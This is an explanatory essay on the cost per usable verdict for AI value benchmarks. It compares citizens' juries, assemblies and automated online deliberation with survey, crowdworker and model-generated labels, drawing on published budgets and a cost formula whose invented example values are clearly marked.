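# What a deliberated value label costs, compared with survey, crowdworker and model-generated labels

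## What a value label is and how to count its cost

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score AI models and compare them. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), it usually combines a test dataset that pairs each input with the desired output and a metric that turns a model's correct and incorrect answers into a score. The desired output is easy to obtain in arithmetic, but a value benchmark covers questions about what is right, acceptable or preferable, so somebody has to supply the reference answer. The cost of that work depends on who does it and how.

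Value benchmarks mostly test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their builders prompt the model with value statements, scenarios or questionnaires, as *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes the practice. Whatever its form, one question or scenario that needs a reference answer is an *item*. Here is an item that can serve as the running example under every method:

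> An elderly man living alone uses an AI assistant that reminds him to take his medicine. He has stopped taking it. Should the assistant tell his daughter?

The permitted answers might be "yes", "no" and "only if he agrees". A *judgment* is one person's or one model's answer to the item. The *label* is what the builders record after combining the judgments. It can be a single answer, usually the majority's, or the distribution, which gives the percentage of judgments for each answer. For value questions, the distribution is often the more accurate record. Even on common AI benchmarks with a single "correct" answer, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people agreed with that answer only about 70% of the time.

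The medicine item is a useful hard case because reasonable people differ on it and the details matter. For *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) interviewed older adults about a system with a read-only view for caregivers. One liked that family could monitor the records, while another found connected recording worrying and wanted everything kept local. You and Zhou conclude that sharing records should require the user's explicit confirmation. That is a sensible default, but it leaves open what to do when the man says no and the medicine is keeping him alive. Robohub's *Survey* (2016) asked readers about a similar case, involving a care robot and an elderly woman who refuses her medication, and varied the health consequences of the refusal. Anyone who wants a considered answer to the medicine item has to settle such details first: what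 the drug does, what happens if he misses a week of it, and whether his daughter already has access to his records. Somebody must write and check that background, which is one reason a considered answer costs more than a quick one.

### Where labels come from

A group deliberates when its members read a briefing, discuss the item with one another and then answer it. Their answers are a *deliberated verdict*, whether or not they agree. The best-known format is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials, seat them in small discussion groups, let them question competing experts, and poll them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the opinion shifts from four such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users.

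In a survey, many respondents answer the same item separately, and they should resemble some population. The strictest surveys use a *probability panel*, a pool of people recruited by random sampling. *Are We Aligned?* (2025), for instance, compares models' answers with those of 607 people who matched the US census profile.

*Crowdworkers* do short paid tasks through an online platform. They too answer alone, but usually only a few of them see any one item, and they are not guaranteed to resemble the public. The method scales well. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes one collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, that holds about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Crowdwork overlaps with surveys. Prolific, a platform on which many researchers hire annotators, also supplied the 4,088 participants for the chatbot experiment by Hewitt and colleagues.

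Finally, a language model can answer the item itself, once or many times, and the builders can combine its answers or pool those of several models. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach furthest. Its models judge one another's outputs against a written set of values, and a weighted consensus of those judgments replaces a human reference answer.

### The cost formula

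Deliberation has the most moving parts, so a formula that covers it can cover the other methods with some terms set to zero.

> **cost per usable verdict** = (fixed cost + participants × (recruitment + honorarium) + sessions × moderation + items × briefing material) ÷ (groups × session yield × usable share)

The numerator is everything the organisers spend, and the denominator is the number of verdicts good enough to enter the benchmark. The table explains each term and gives it an **invented value**.

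| Term | What it covers | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Spending that does not grow with items or participants: designing the process, setting up software, ethics approval | $6,000 |
| Participants | Everyone the organisers recruit and pay | 60 |
| Recruitment | Finding and screening one participant, including panel or platform fees | $20 |
| Honorarium | Payment to one participant for taking part | $80 |
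| Sessions | Meetings of a single group | 10 |
| Moderation | Keeping one session on topic, on time and open to all members, by a person or by software | $150 |
| Items | Questions that need a label | 20 |
| Briefing material | Background on one item, written and checked | $75 |
| Groups | Sets of people who discuss together, here six to a group | 10 |
| Session yield | Items that one group discusses and decides in one session | 4 |
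| Usable share | Verdicts that survive dropout, attention checks and exclusions, as a share of all verdicts | 75% |

The total cost is $6,000 + 60 × $100 + 10 × $150 + 20 × $75 = $15,000. Ten groups deciding four items each produce 40 verdicts, of which 30 are usable. A usable verdict on the medicine item therefore costs $500.

Planners tend to give too little attention to the number of items a group completes per session. If groups completed five items instead of four at no extra expense, the cost per item would fall to $400. Cutting the honorarium by a quarter would lower it only to $460, and participants would notice the cut. But a fifth item leaves less time for each of the others, and with enough added items the group would be voting rather than deliberating.

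A lower usable share raises the cost of each usable label, since organisers also pay for the verdicts they throw away. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a language-annotation project, the researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 paid crowdworkers, which more than doubled the price of a usable example. Losing participants is probably a bigger problem for groups, because two people leaving a group of six may spoil the verdict for everyone who stayed, whereas a crowdworker's failed attention check removes only that person's judgments.

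The formula assumes that each group meets once. If groups meet again, the denominator must be multiplied by the number of sessions per group to count the later verdicts. For people who answer alone, the moderation cost is zero and each person counts as a group of one, so the result is a cost per usable judgment. For a language model, the fees for running it replace recruitment and honoraria. Writing the item's wording costs about the same under every method, so it cancels out of a comparison but still belongs in a budget.

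### Why published prices rarely compare

Researchers quote the price of annotation in several units, often without saying which. The $15,000 above can correctly be quoted in three ways. It comes to $62.50 for each of the 240 individual judgments (60 people, four items each) and $500 for each of the 30 usable verdicts. If each of the 20 items keeps at least one usable verdict, it also comes to $750 per label.

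Cost per judgment and cost per label also differ in crowdwork. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three students annotated each text and a majority vote decided the label, so each label required three judgments. To convert between the two costs, a reader must know how many people answered each item. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) says every paper should report this number, along with compensation, which papers on language technology often leave out.

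The $500 is an **average cost**, total spending divided by total output. **Marginal cost** is the extra spending that one more verdict or one more item causes. If the organisers add an eleventh group to discuss four of the existing items, they pay six more people ($600) and moderate one more session ($150). At the same usable share, they get three more verdicts for $750, or $250 each, because the design work and briefings are already done. If the new group takes four new items instead, the briefings add $300 and each verdict costs $350. Healthcare Economist, a blog, makes the same point about medical programmes, where treating one more person need not cost the average because the fixed costs may not rise.

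The gap between average and marginal cost narrows as a project grows. With ten times as many participants, sessions and items on the same $6,000 of design work, the average cost in the example falls from $500 to $320. A small pilot therefore makes deliberation look more expensive than it would be in a large project, while a marginal cost taken from a large project understates what a newcomer will pay. Marginal costs also rise in steps, because the smallest purchase is a whole session, not a single verdict.

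Whether the average or the marginal cost matters depends on the choice being made. Culyer argues in *Cost, context and decisions in Health Economics and cost-effectiveness analysis* that cost is always tied to a decision, and even the line between fixed and variable spending shifts with the decision. Someone choosing whether to run a deliberation at all should use the average cost, and someone choosing whether to add a group to those already meeting should use the marginal cost.

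The last confusion, between **worker pay and full cost**, probably distorts published figures the most. In the invented example, honoraria come to $4,800, or $160 per usable verdict. A paper that reported only that amount would give less than a third of the true cost. Real budgets show a similar but smaller gap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers' pay for the main phase was just over half of the bill for human annotation. The rest went to a test run, a pilot and the platform's fee, which alone was a quarter of the total. The bill doesn't include the researchers' own hours.

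Staff time is the easiest cost to overlook because it is covered by existing salaries. Kunilovskaya and colleagues are unusual in having priced theirs, at about €6,300 for annotating 41 papers by hand. A tally of crowdworker payments would leave that work out. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* observes a similar omission for model-generated labels, where methodological papers tend to treat the fees for sending prompts to a model as the whole cost of annotation. The hours people spend writing the prompts and checking the answers belong in the fixed cost.

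iDSI's *Measurement of Costs*, a guide for health economists, recommends counting donated resources and those paid for by another organisation, since they could have been used for something else. This matters for value labels because builders often reuse old data. Hewitt and colleagues took their standard from polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had already run, and *Are We Aligned?* took its human answers from the published figures of an earlier study. The reference data cost both studies next to nothing. A builder whose items are new, as the medicine item would be, has no such poll to reuse and must pay the full price.

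### Currency and year

Every price from here on appears first in its original currency and year, then in 2026 US dollars. The conversion first raises the original amount to 2026 prices using inflation in the country where the money was spent, then exchanges it into dollars at the 2026 market rate. *Adjusting for Inflation and Currency Changes Within Health Economic Studies* (Turner, Lauer and colleagues, 2019) recommends this order when most of the spending goes on things that people buy locally, such as labour, and labour is most of the cost of a human label. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cost of $100 in Vietnam in 2006 becomes about $172 in 2016 prices by this method, but about $117 if the analyst converts to dollars first and then applies US inflation. The difference is much smaller between countries with similar inflation.

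If a study paid people in pounds but published its costs in dollars, we convert the amount back into pounds at the old exchange rate before the first step. Spending originally in US dollars needs only the adjustment for US inflation.

A report can convert costs between currencies at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parities, which correct for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others. EPPI-Centre's *CCEMG* (2024), a free online cost converter, also adjusts for the year first, but then uses purchasing power parities. These suit a comparison of what a method costs in local terms, but a funder with a budget in dollars pays the market rate.

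## Pricing a verdict from a citizens' jury or assembly

Most formal in-person deliberation serves a town council or another public authority, so public budgets are the best evidence of what it costs. In the usual formats, the *citizens' jury* and the *citizens' assembly*, residents chosen by lottery learn about a public question, discuss it over several days and recommend what to do. Citizens in Power treats the two as basically the same process in its *Citizens' Jury and Citizens' Assembly cost calculator*, and uses "assembly" for those with more than 40 participants.

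The 2026 dollar amounts below use rounded inflation and exchange rates. Australian prices rose by roughly half between 2011 and 2026, and Canadian and German prices by about 4% between 2024 and 2026. An Australian dollar is worth about US$0.70, a pound US$1.35 and a euro US$1.17. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) equates CAD 750,000 with about US$550,000, which puts the Canadian dollar at about US$0.73. The British prices are undated, so their conversions leave out inflation and are probably a little low.

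### From the invitation to the report

Involve, a British charity that specialises in public participation, publishes an indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours. These are the lines in Involve's *Frequently asked questions*:

| Step | Indicative cost | 2026 US$ |
|---|---|---|
| Participants: invitations, lottery, gifts of about £75 a day, travel | £20,000–£30,000 | $27,000–$40,500 |
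| Expert speakers and advisers: expenses | £500–£1,500 | $700–$2,000 |
| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 | $10,100–$20,300 |
| Preparation and design, including briefing materials | £15,000–£25,000 | $20,300–$33,800 |
| Running the meetings: facilitators and support staff | £20,000–£30,000 | $27,000–$40,500 |
| Report and contact with participants | £3,000–£6,000 | $4,100–$8,100 |
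| **Total** | **£66,000–£107,500** | **$89,100–$145,100** |

Organisers recruit members by a two-stage lottery. They write to thousands of random households, then draw members from the people who reply so that the group resembles the local population. Few people reply. Burnaby, a city next to Vancouver, posted 26,000 letters for its 2024 assembly and got 579 responses, according to *Ready, Set, Show*, a set of slides in which organisers presented their assemblies to one another. Gibsons, a seaside town of about 5,000 people in the same province, wrote to every household and drew 25 members from 274 applicants. Yasin and Adams (2024) report in *Gibsons Residents Assembly* that recruitment cost CAD 13,685 for the organisation that ran the lottery and CAD 3,050 for printing and postage. This comes to CAD 669 ($510) per member, excluding any payment for attending.

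Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed deliberative processes for the OECD and found that about half of those with a known preparation time needed 12 weeks or more before the members first met. In that time, staff settle the question, find speakers and put together the briefing.

Speakers cost little if they are paid only their expenses, as Involve assumes, but the Australian accounts below show that they can cost more. The meetings also need a lead facilitator and usually someone at each table, and facilitation costs rise with every extra day.

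The final vote costs almost nothing. In *DIY Democracy*, a guide to low-cost juries, Barker and Leman suggest giving each juror coloured stickers to place beside the recommendations they support. Adding another ten recommendations to the board takes a few minutes. The number of items a jury voted on is therefore a poor guide to how much work it did.

Two other Involve pages give higher figures. *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* gives a range of £60,000 to £200,000 ($81,000 to $270,000) for 12 to 30 people, and *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives £150,000 to £750,000 ($203,000 to $1.01 million) for 50 to 250. The itemised budget for 50 people is well below the bottom of the assembly range. Another Involve page puts a two-day jury at only £15,000 to £20,000 ($20,300 to $27,000). Some of this variation must be due to inflation and some to differences in length and ambition.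 A planner who picks one of these numbers without checking what it includes could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### The Australian accounts

Indicative budgets are guesses about future spending. The best itemised record of money actually spent is *The ASTUTE Health study protocol* (Watt, Hiller and colleagues, 2012, *Implementation Science*). The researchers ran two deliberations on public health funding in Australia. Participants in the first considered whether to change the criteria for subsidising assisted reproduction, such as IVF, and those in the second considered what should count in deciding how far to subsidise blood tests for vitamin B12 and folate.

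| Expense | Assisted reproduction (A$) | Blood tests (A$) | Both (2026 US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honoraria | 7,849 | 11,231 | 20,000 |
| Participant recruitment | 3,653 | 3,500 | 7,500 |
| Food, drinks and room hire | 7,293 | 9,887 | 18,000 |
| Equipment hire | – | 427 | 400 |
| Expert witnesses | 7,040 | 9,152 | 17,000 |
| Facilitation | 6,978 | 3,600 | 11,100 |
| Costs associated with facilitation | 5,608 | 2,622 | 8,600 |
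| Stenography | 7,514 | 6,913 | 15,100 |
| Flights, participants | – | 1,663 | 1,700 |
| Flights, researchers | 2,474 | 2,752 | 5,500 |
| Accommodation, participants | – | 160 | 200 |
| Accommodation, other | 350 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Project management | 4,800 | 4,800 | 10,100 |
| Staff salaries (administrative support) | 35,000 | 35,000 | 73,500 |
| Other operating costs | 1,945 | 531 | 2,600 |
| **Total** | **90,504** | **93,041** | **192,700** |

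Honoraria are about a tenth of the total cost. Salaries and project management are more than four tenths, excluding the lead investigators' time. The table also excludes the systematic reviews of the medical evidence, which had already been paid for. The researchers based most of what they told participants on these reviews, which correspond to the briefing for each item in a benchmark.

Each column gives the cost of several separate groups rather than one jury. Doctors, patients and members of the public discussed assisted reproduction separately, so that the experts and interested parties would not dominate. Four groups considered the blood tests: general practitioners, specialists, pathology providers and the public. Only the two public groups, with 14 and 11 people, look much like a citizens' jury. The combined spending averages about A$26,000 ($27,500) for each of the seven groups, or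 about A$2,600 ($2,700) for each of the 71 participants.

A benchmark builder who paid for those seven groups might not get seven usable verdicts. Four of the 14 members of the public who discussed assisted reproduction did not take part in the second round. Watt and colleagues also chose not to offer ready-made options, and they warn that participants may never agree on a single outcome. That suited their research, but a benchmark needs scorable answers, so the organisers would have to have participants vote on "yes", "no" and "only if he agrees" at the end.

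### Gibsons, person by person

In early 2024, the 25 members of the Gibsons assembly spent 30 hours over five Sundays on one question: how the town could best plan for the future and meet the housing needs of its growing population. *Ready, Set, Show* gives the total cost as CAD 84,000 ($64,000), including staff overtime, honoraria, childcare, transport and meals. That is CAD 3,360 ($2,560) per person, or CAD 112 ($85) per person-hour.

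Members received an honorarium of CAD 225 a session, or about CAD 28,000 for everyone over five sessions. Recruitment cost another CAD 17,000. That leaves about CAD 39,000 of the CAD 84,000 total for facilitation, overtime, food, childcare and everything else. This seems low for a project whose first partnership meetings took place half a year before the members met, and I suspect the total includes staff overtime but not ordinary salaries. A Canadian housing agency funded the university team that designed and ran the assembly, and the town supplied space and staff. If their ordinary salaries are excluded, the true cost is a good deal higher. Adding the Australian figure for salaries and project management, about $42,000 per deliberation, would raise the cost of the Gibsons assembly from $64,000 to $106,000.

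Participant stipends are a poor guide to an assembly's total cost, as Boulder, Colorado, shows. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) advertised places for 48 people at seven full-day Saturday sessions, with a stipend of $1,000 ($1,030 in 2026 prices) plus meals, childcare and interpretation. Gibsons paid its members a similar amount, CAD 1,125 ($860) for five days, but its total spending per member was more than twice Boulder's stipend. Boulder's assembly would cost about $150,000 if stipends made up a third of the total, as honoraria did in Gibsons, and nearly $480,000 if they made up a tenth, as in Australia. Boulder kept cash spending down by building expertise among its own staff and working with universities, so the total also depends on whether it includes staff and university time.

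Assemblies differ widely even after allowing for size and length:

| Process | Total | Members | Hours each | Per person-hour | 2026 US$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Berliners' Assembly | €23,000 | 26 | 24 | €37 | $45 |
| Involve's indicative budget | £66,000–£107,500 | 50 | 32 | £41–£67 | $56–$91 |
| Gibsons | CAD 84,000 | 25 | 30 | CAD 112 | $85 |
| Victoria and Saanich | CAD 750,000 | 48 | about 63 | CAD 250 | $190 |
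| Burnaby | CAD 550,000 | 40 | 52 | CAD 264 | $200 |

The hours for Victoria and Saanich, two neighbouring Canadian municipalities, come from City of Victoria's *Victoria-Saanich Citizens' Assembly*, which counts 3,000 hours across all members. Burnaby and Gibsons make the most useful comparison because the same university centre ran both in the same province and year. An hour of a member's time cost more than twice as much in Burnaby. Burnaby also held parallel dialogues in several languages, and its organisers later advised others to scale back "production value". The Berlin assembly was a university experiment within a larger EU-funded project, which probably covered some of its costs.

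### One question, ten or fifty

An organiser pays for days and people, whatever number of questions they discuss. The cost per verdict therefore depends heavily on a number that most budgets don't contain. In the table, the whole jury or assembly gives one verdict on each question, and the total stays the same however many questions it takes:

| Process | Total (2026 US$) | 1 question | 10 questions | 50 questions |
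|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibsons | 64,000 | 64,000 | 6,400 | 1,280 |
| Australian deliberation, average of two | 96,000 | 96,000 | 9,600 | 1,900 |
| Involve's indicative budget, midpoint | 117,000 | 117,000 | 11,700 | 2,300 |
| Involve's jury range | 81,000–270,000 | 81,000–270,000 | 8,100–27,000 | 1,600–5,400 |
| Involve's assembly range | 203,000–1,010,000 | 203,000–1,010,000 | 20,300–101,000 | 4,100–20,300 |

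The one-question column is closest to normal practice. Involve's example of an impactful jury is Jersey's, in which 23 residents considered whether to permit assisted dying and under what circumstances. Victoria, Saanich and the provincial government each paid a third of the CAD 750,000 ($570,000) cost of the citizens' assembly there, mainly to find out whether residents who had studied a merger of the two municipalities would favour it.

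In 30 hours, a jury can spend three hours on each of ten questions or 36 minutes on each of fifty, including time for introductions, briefings, speakers and lunch. *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service* describes a one-day jury in South Korea that heard three experts in the morning and spent the afternoon on one main question and three sub-questions about insurance for dental implants. If that pace is typical, a jury would answer about 20 questions in five days, provided they came in related sets of four that could share a morning's evidence.

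*Citizens' Juries*, a study of older adults' views on smart homes and health technology, used a format closer to a benchmark. Its two juries each met for about four hours, including lunch, and recommended how to handle each of a series of dilemmas. The medicine item would fit well in such a session, but a juror would have far less time to hear evidence or change her mind than she would over five Sundays.

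### Why recommendations are the wrong unit

Most assemblies end with a list of recommendations. Dividing the total cost by the number of recommendations gives CAD 14,000 ($10,700) each for Gibsons, which produced six, and about CAD 23,000 ($17,500) each for Burnaby, which produced 24. Both figures understate the cost of a question that the members really discussed.

One reason is that the recommendations all answer a single question. The Gibsons members learned about planning law, building costs and the local housing supply once, and used that knowledge for all six recommendations. Six unrelated questions would have needed six sets of evidence. Items can share a briefing only if they are on the same subject, so a builder might give a jury ten items about AI in home care but should not expect the same price for ten items on ten subjects.

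Members also don't divide their time evenly among proposals. Suppose a group of 25 spends nearly all of its 30 hours arguing over two proposals, then approves four others in the last half hour because nobody objects. At Gibsons' cost, the two debated verdicts cost about $32,000 each and the other four almost nothing, so the average of $10,700 is far from the cost of any of them. Organisers of a climate assembly in Catalonia reported a similar problem, with members lacking time for the controversial recommendations, which also had the most potential impact. Barker and Leman suggest that a jury facing twenty or more proposals choose the top seven or eight early on, so that a few get proper attention.

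Ballot lines are an even worse unit, because organisers can split one recommendation into three lines and cut the apparent price by two thirds without any further discussion. The sensible unit is a question that the agenda gives its own discussion time and decision. Organisers can count these from the timetable before spending any money.

Public deliberation is an awkward fit for benchmarks. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce guidance against using deliberation for questions that need only a "yes" or "no". Juries are good at working out what an acceptable policy would look like, and many benchmark items require much less. A benchmark builder who reduces a five-day discussion to one of three permitted answers wastes most of what they paid for, unless the benchmark also records the jury's reasons.

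### What budgets leave out and what a benchmark could drop

Staff time is the largest cost that budgets commonly omit. Citizens in Power's calculator lists the organisation's own time first, and includes evaluation, communications, follow-up and a contingency fund as separate costs. Budgets also omit rooms provided for free. Gibsons held three of its five sessions in the town hall, but a research group without a council to lend it a room would have to rent one.

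The cost of evaluation is often missing because no evaluation was done. Only 7% of the processes in the OECD's data had an independent evaluation, while two thirds relied on an anonymous survey of the participants. Another department usually pays for communications. The price ranges in Involve's *How much do participatory processes cost?* cover running the process but exclude publicity and follow-up.

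Together, these omitted costs can exceed the published budget. New America reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, gave its assembly $150,000 ($155,000), but that private support, help from nonprofits and volunteered staff time brought its value closer to $500,000.

Several signs suggest that a total is incomplete:

- The budget has no salaries, or only overtime.
- Payments to participants make up more than about a third of the total. In Gibsons they were a third, and there some salaries were probably missing.
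- The figure is one funder's contribution. City of Burnaby's *OCP* (2023), a report to the city council, mentions CAD 150,000 (about $120,000), which was the city's share of a wider climate initiative that included the assembly. The assembly alone cost about CAD 550,000.
- There is a line for speakers but none for writing or checking what the members read.
- The cost per person-hour is below about $50. That is possible, but somebody else is probably paying for the staff or the building.

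A benchmark would avoid some of the costs of a public assembly. No council has to respond to the label on the medicine item, whereas Burnaby's council promised a formal public response to each recommendation. The organisers there also promised to bring representatives back to comment on the draft plan. A benchmark could omit both steps, along with public meetings, a press campaign and most of the final report. Recordings and transcription software could replace the stenographer, who accounted for about 8% of the Australian total. Online sessions would also remove venue and travel costs.

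Part of the money saved on follow-up would have to go on more invitations and higher pay. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, describes a public institution's commitment to consider the recommendations as the main motivation for taking part. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also attribute high response rates and low dropout to official commitment. People who would give up five Sundays to shape their town may not do so to help score a chatbot, at least not for the same honorarium.

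### Three prices for a usable verdict

The low, central and high estimates below combine the real budgets with assumptions about how a benchmark would use them.

The low estimate starts from Gibsons' $64,000, with donated rooms and salaries, and adds 50 written briefings at an invented price of $75 each. The 25 members split into four tables, and each table takes a different quarter of the 50 items. Each item gets more than two hours instead of 36 minutes, but its verdict comes from about six people instead of 25. If nine in ten verdicts are usable, each usable verdict costs about $1,500.

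In the central estimate, all 25 members discuss ten questions for a total of $106,000, including the missing salaries. The money saved on reports and official follow-up covers the extra briefings. If one question ends without a usable answer, the other nine cost about $12,000 each. In the high estimate, a whole jury discusses a single contested question, at a cost at the top of Involve's range.

| Estimate | Total (2026 US$) | Usable verdicts | Cost per usable verdict |
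|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67,750 | 45 | **$1,500** |
| Central | 106,000 | 9 | **$12,000** |
| High | 270,000 | 1 | **$270,000** |

The high figure is 180 times the low one. A factor of four comes from the difference in total budget and the remaining factor of 45 from the number of usable verdicts, so a planner should settle the timetable before negotiating the price of the venue.

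## Pricing a verdict from online deliberation with automated moderation

Participants in a Deliberative Poll take one survey before their discussions and another afterwards. They don't have to agree or write recommendations. Each person answers the second survey alone, so the result is a distribution of answers to questions the organisers set in advance, which is far easier to use in a benchmark than a jury's report.

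From the 1990s, organisers of deliberative polls had to bring a few hundred people to one place and train a moderator for every small group. Since 2018, researchers at Stanford have also run these polls by video, with software doing most of the moderating. This removes some of an assembly's largest costs, but more of them remain than one might expect.

### How the software runs a discussion

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which the three built and more than 30,000 people have used. It puts 8 to 15 people in a video room for about an hour. One person speaks at a time, for up to 45 seconds, and others who want to speak join a queue that everyone can see. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private prompt, which may include an argument from the briefing that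 the group has barely discussed.

Any participant can propose moving to the next item, and the group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree. If the group never agrees to move on, the software closes the item at 120% of its allotted time. A session usually covers three to six items. In a one-hour session, instructions take about five minutes and writing questions for the experts takes another 15, which leaves 40 minutes for the items. With four items and ten people, each person gets about a minute per item, or slightly more than one turn.

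The medicine item, which permits three answers, would fit this format because the platform can display a list of considerations instead of arguments for and against. The platform's own polls cover only procedure, so a survey would have to collect the judgments. A benchmark builder should ask the question right after the session and record which room each participant was in, so that the groups' verdicts can be told apart.

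A few administrators still watch all the rooms at once, the software alerts them to abusive language, and helpdesk staff deal with broken microphones.

### Evidence that groups can manage without a moderator

*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compares a Japanese poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. The online poll was probably the April 2020 one on solar power in Tokyo, which had 157 participants. It performed about as well as the in-person poll, with early signs of more equal participation by men and women. This is weak evidence by itself, because the two polls involved different people at different times and the researchers were evaluating their own software.

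The Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 was a much better test because the organisers assigned people to formats at random. Of its 671 participants, 200 met in a Helsinki hotel with human moderators, 234 met on Zoom with human moderators, and 237 used the Stanford platform. They spent a weekend in groups of about ten, discussing four citizens' initiatives on drug consumption rooms, cannabis, fuel tax and diesel tax. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports that the procedure was otherwise the same.

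Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats. *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' full report, shows that across all participants, average support for legalising cannabis rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on a scale of 0 to 10, while support for abolishing the diesel tax fell from 6.1 to 4.9. The *Annual Report 2023* (2024) of Samforsk, a research institute at Åbo Akademi University, adds that opinions changed slightly more in person than online.

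Even a slight difference could matter for a benchmark when an item is close. Only a little over half of the Finnish participants supported legalising cannabis after the discussions, so a somewhat smaller shift might have produced the opposite majority. Recording the whole distribution of answers, rather than only the winning one, makes a benchmark less sensitive to such differences.

Participants were also less satisfied with the automated platform. In person, 95% were very or fairly satisfied, compared with 93% on Zoom with a human moderator and 83% on the automated platform, so most of the drop came from replacing the moderator. In a 2026 chapter, Gelauff and colleagues mention a similar randomised trial in Nepal, using audio only, in which the Finnish findings on opinion change mostly held despite more technical difficulties. The evidence supports using automated moderation to collect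 considered answers, even if participants prefer a human moderator.

### Which budget lines remain

Kaisa Herne, one of the Finnish project's leaders, called the automated format "considerably less expensive", but Lovio's article gives no figure. The prices below therefore combine the Finnish honorarium, items from the jury and assembly budgets, and some **invented values**.

| Budget line | With automated moderation | Starting price (2026 US$) |
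|---|---|---|
| Travel, hotels, venue and meals | Disappear | 0 |
| Moderators | Disappear from the rooms | 0 |
| Supervision and helpdesk | Remain | 50 per staff hour (invented) |
| Recruitment | Remains | 1 per letter, plus 10,400 to run the lottery |
| Honorarium | Remains | 120–170 per day |
| Briefing material | Remains | 75–1,500 per item (invented) |
| Expert speakers | Optional | 8,500 per event |
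| Platform | New | 0–5,000 per event (invented) |
| Organisers' salaries | Remain | 42,000 per event |

The venue and the running of the meetings make up about 42% of Involve's indicative budget for a local assembly. Meeting online saves most of that, but some support staff are still needed.

The honorarium varies surprisingly little. Every Finnish participant received €200 for the weekend, whatever the format. That is about $240, or $120 a day, if Finnish prices rose by 3% between 2023 and 2026. Boulder's stipend works out at nearly $150 a day and Gibsons' at about $170. Honoraria apparently aren't much lower for people who take part from home, even though they don't have to travel.

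Briefings may need more work online because the agenda partly replaces the moderator. In Finland, the organisers wrote the information pack with a specialist from parliament's information service, had eight outside experts comment on it, and turned it into a video. An eyewitness account in Democracy Journal of an American poll describes similar stages of drafting and review and calls the process "expensive and immensely time-consuming", even though the participants met online. For a short benchmark item, $75 might buy a checked page of background, but it wouldn't buy a video and a review by people on both sides of the question.

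Organisers' salaries do not shrink much either. Someone still has to choose the items, write the surveys, schedule the rooms and answer hundreds of emails. The $42,000 is the average for salaries and project management in the two Australian deliberations, and is probably the least certain of the large figures here. The lottery fee is the one Gibsons paid.

### What recruitment yield does to the price

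Gibsons spent about $2,300 on writing to every household, or roughly $1 a letter if the town has a little over 2,000 of them. The number of letters behind each participant varies far more than the price of a letter, as other Finnish panels show. The figures for the regional panels come from Pekonen, Ikäheimo and Saloranta (2024), in *Better deliberated decisions through citizens' panels*:

| Process | Invited | Volunteered | Took part or selected | Letters per person | Cost at $1 a letter |
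|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Parliament | 30,000 | 2,333 | 671 | 45 | $45 |
| Central Uusimaa | 5,000 | about 250 | 50 | 100 | $100 |
| Pirkanmaa | 8,000 | 263 | 43 | 186 | $186 |
| Central Finland | 10,000 | 190 | 35 | 286 | $286 |

The Citizens' Parliament also sent everyone a reminder, which would double its figure to about $90 if it went by post.

Part of the difference arises because nearly 8% of the people invited to the Citizens' Parliament volunteered, compared with 2% in Central Finland. The rest comes from the surplus of volunteers that organisers keep to balance the group by age, education and region. A benchmark could save money by using more of its volunteers, but the group would resemble the population less closely. A small event is likely to cost more per person either way, because it needs a decent surplus in every category.

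Organisers can also recruit through polling firms. For the October 2023 Meta Community Forum, a Deliberative Poll about AI chatbots, YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,476 were interested, the organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part. The organisers paid for more than ten interviews per participant, though a short interview with an existing panellist may well cost less than a letter campaign. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so this is a weaker random sample than Finland's.

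Turnout was also hard to predict. The forum aimed for 200 people in each country and got almost twice as many. At the Finnish honorarium, the extra 745 people would have cost about $179,000. A builder with a fixed budget should cap attendance and decide beforehand what to pay people who arrive after the rooms are full.

### Questions asked and questions discussed

The closing survey of a Deliberative Poll makes it easy to overstate how much the groups deliberated. Participants in the October 2023 forum rated 38 policy proposals, all on the agenda. Chang and colleagues group the proposals under 12 questions, such as whether chatbots should tell users they are bots and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

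The 12 questions are a better count of what the groups discussed than the 38 proposals. Participants were scheduled for 3.8 hours of discussion over four sessions, according to event data published by Gelauff and colleagues. If instructions and questions for the experts took the usual 20 minutes of each session, 148 minutes remained. That is about 12 minutes per question but less than four per proposal. Four minutes is enough for five full turns, so at most half of a group of ten could have taken a full turn on each proposal.

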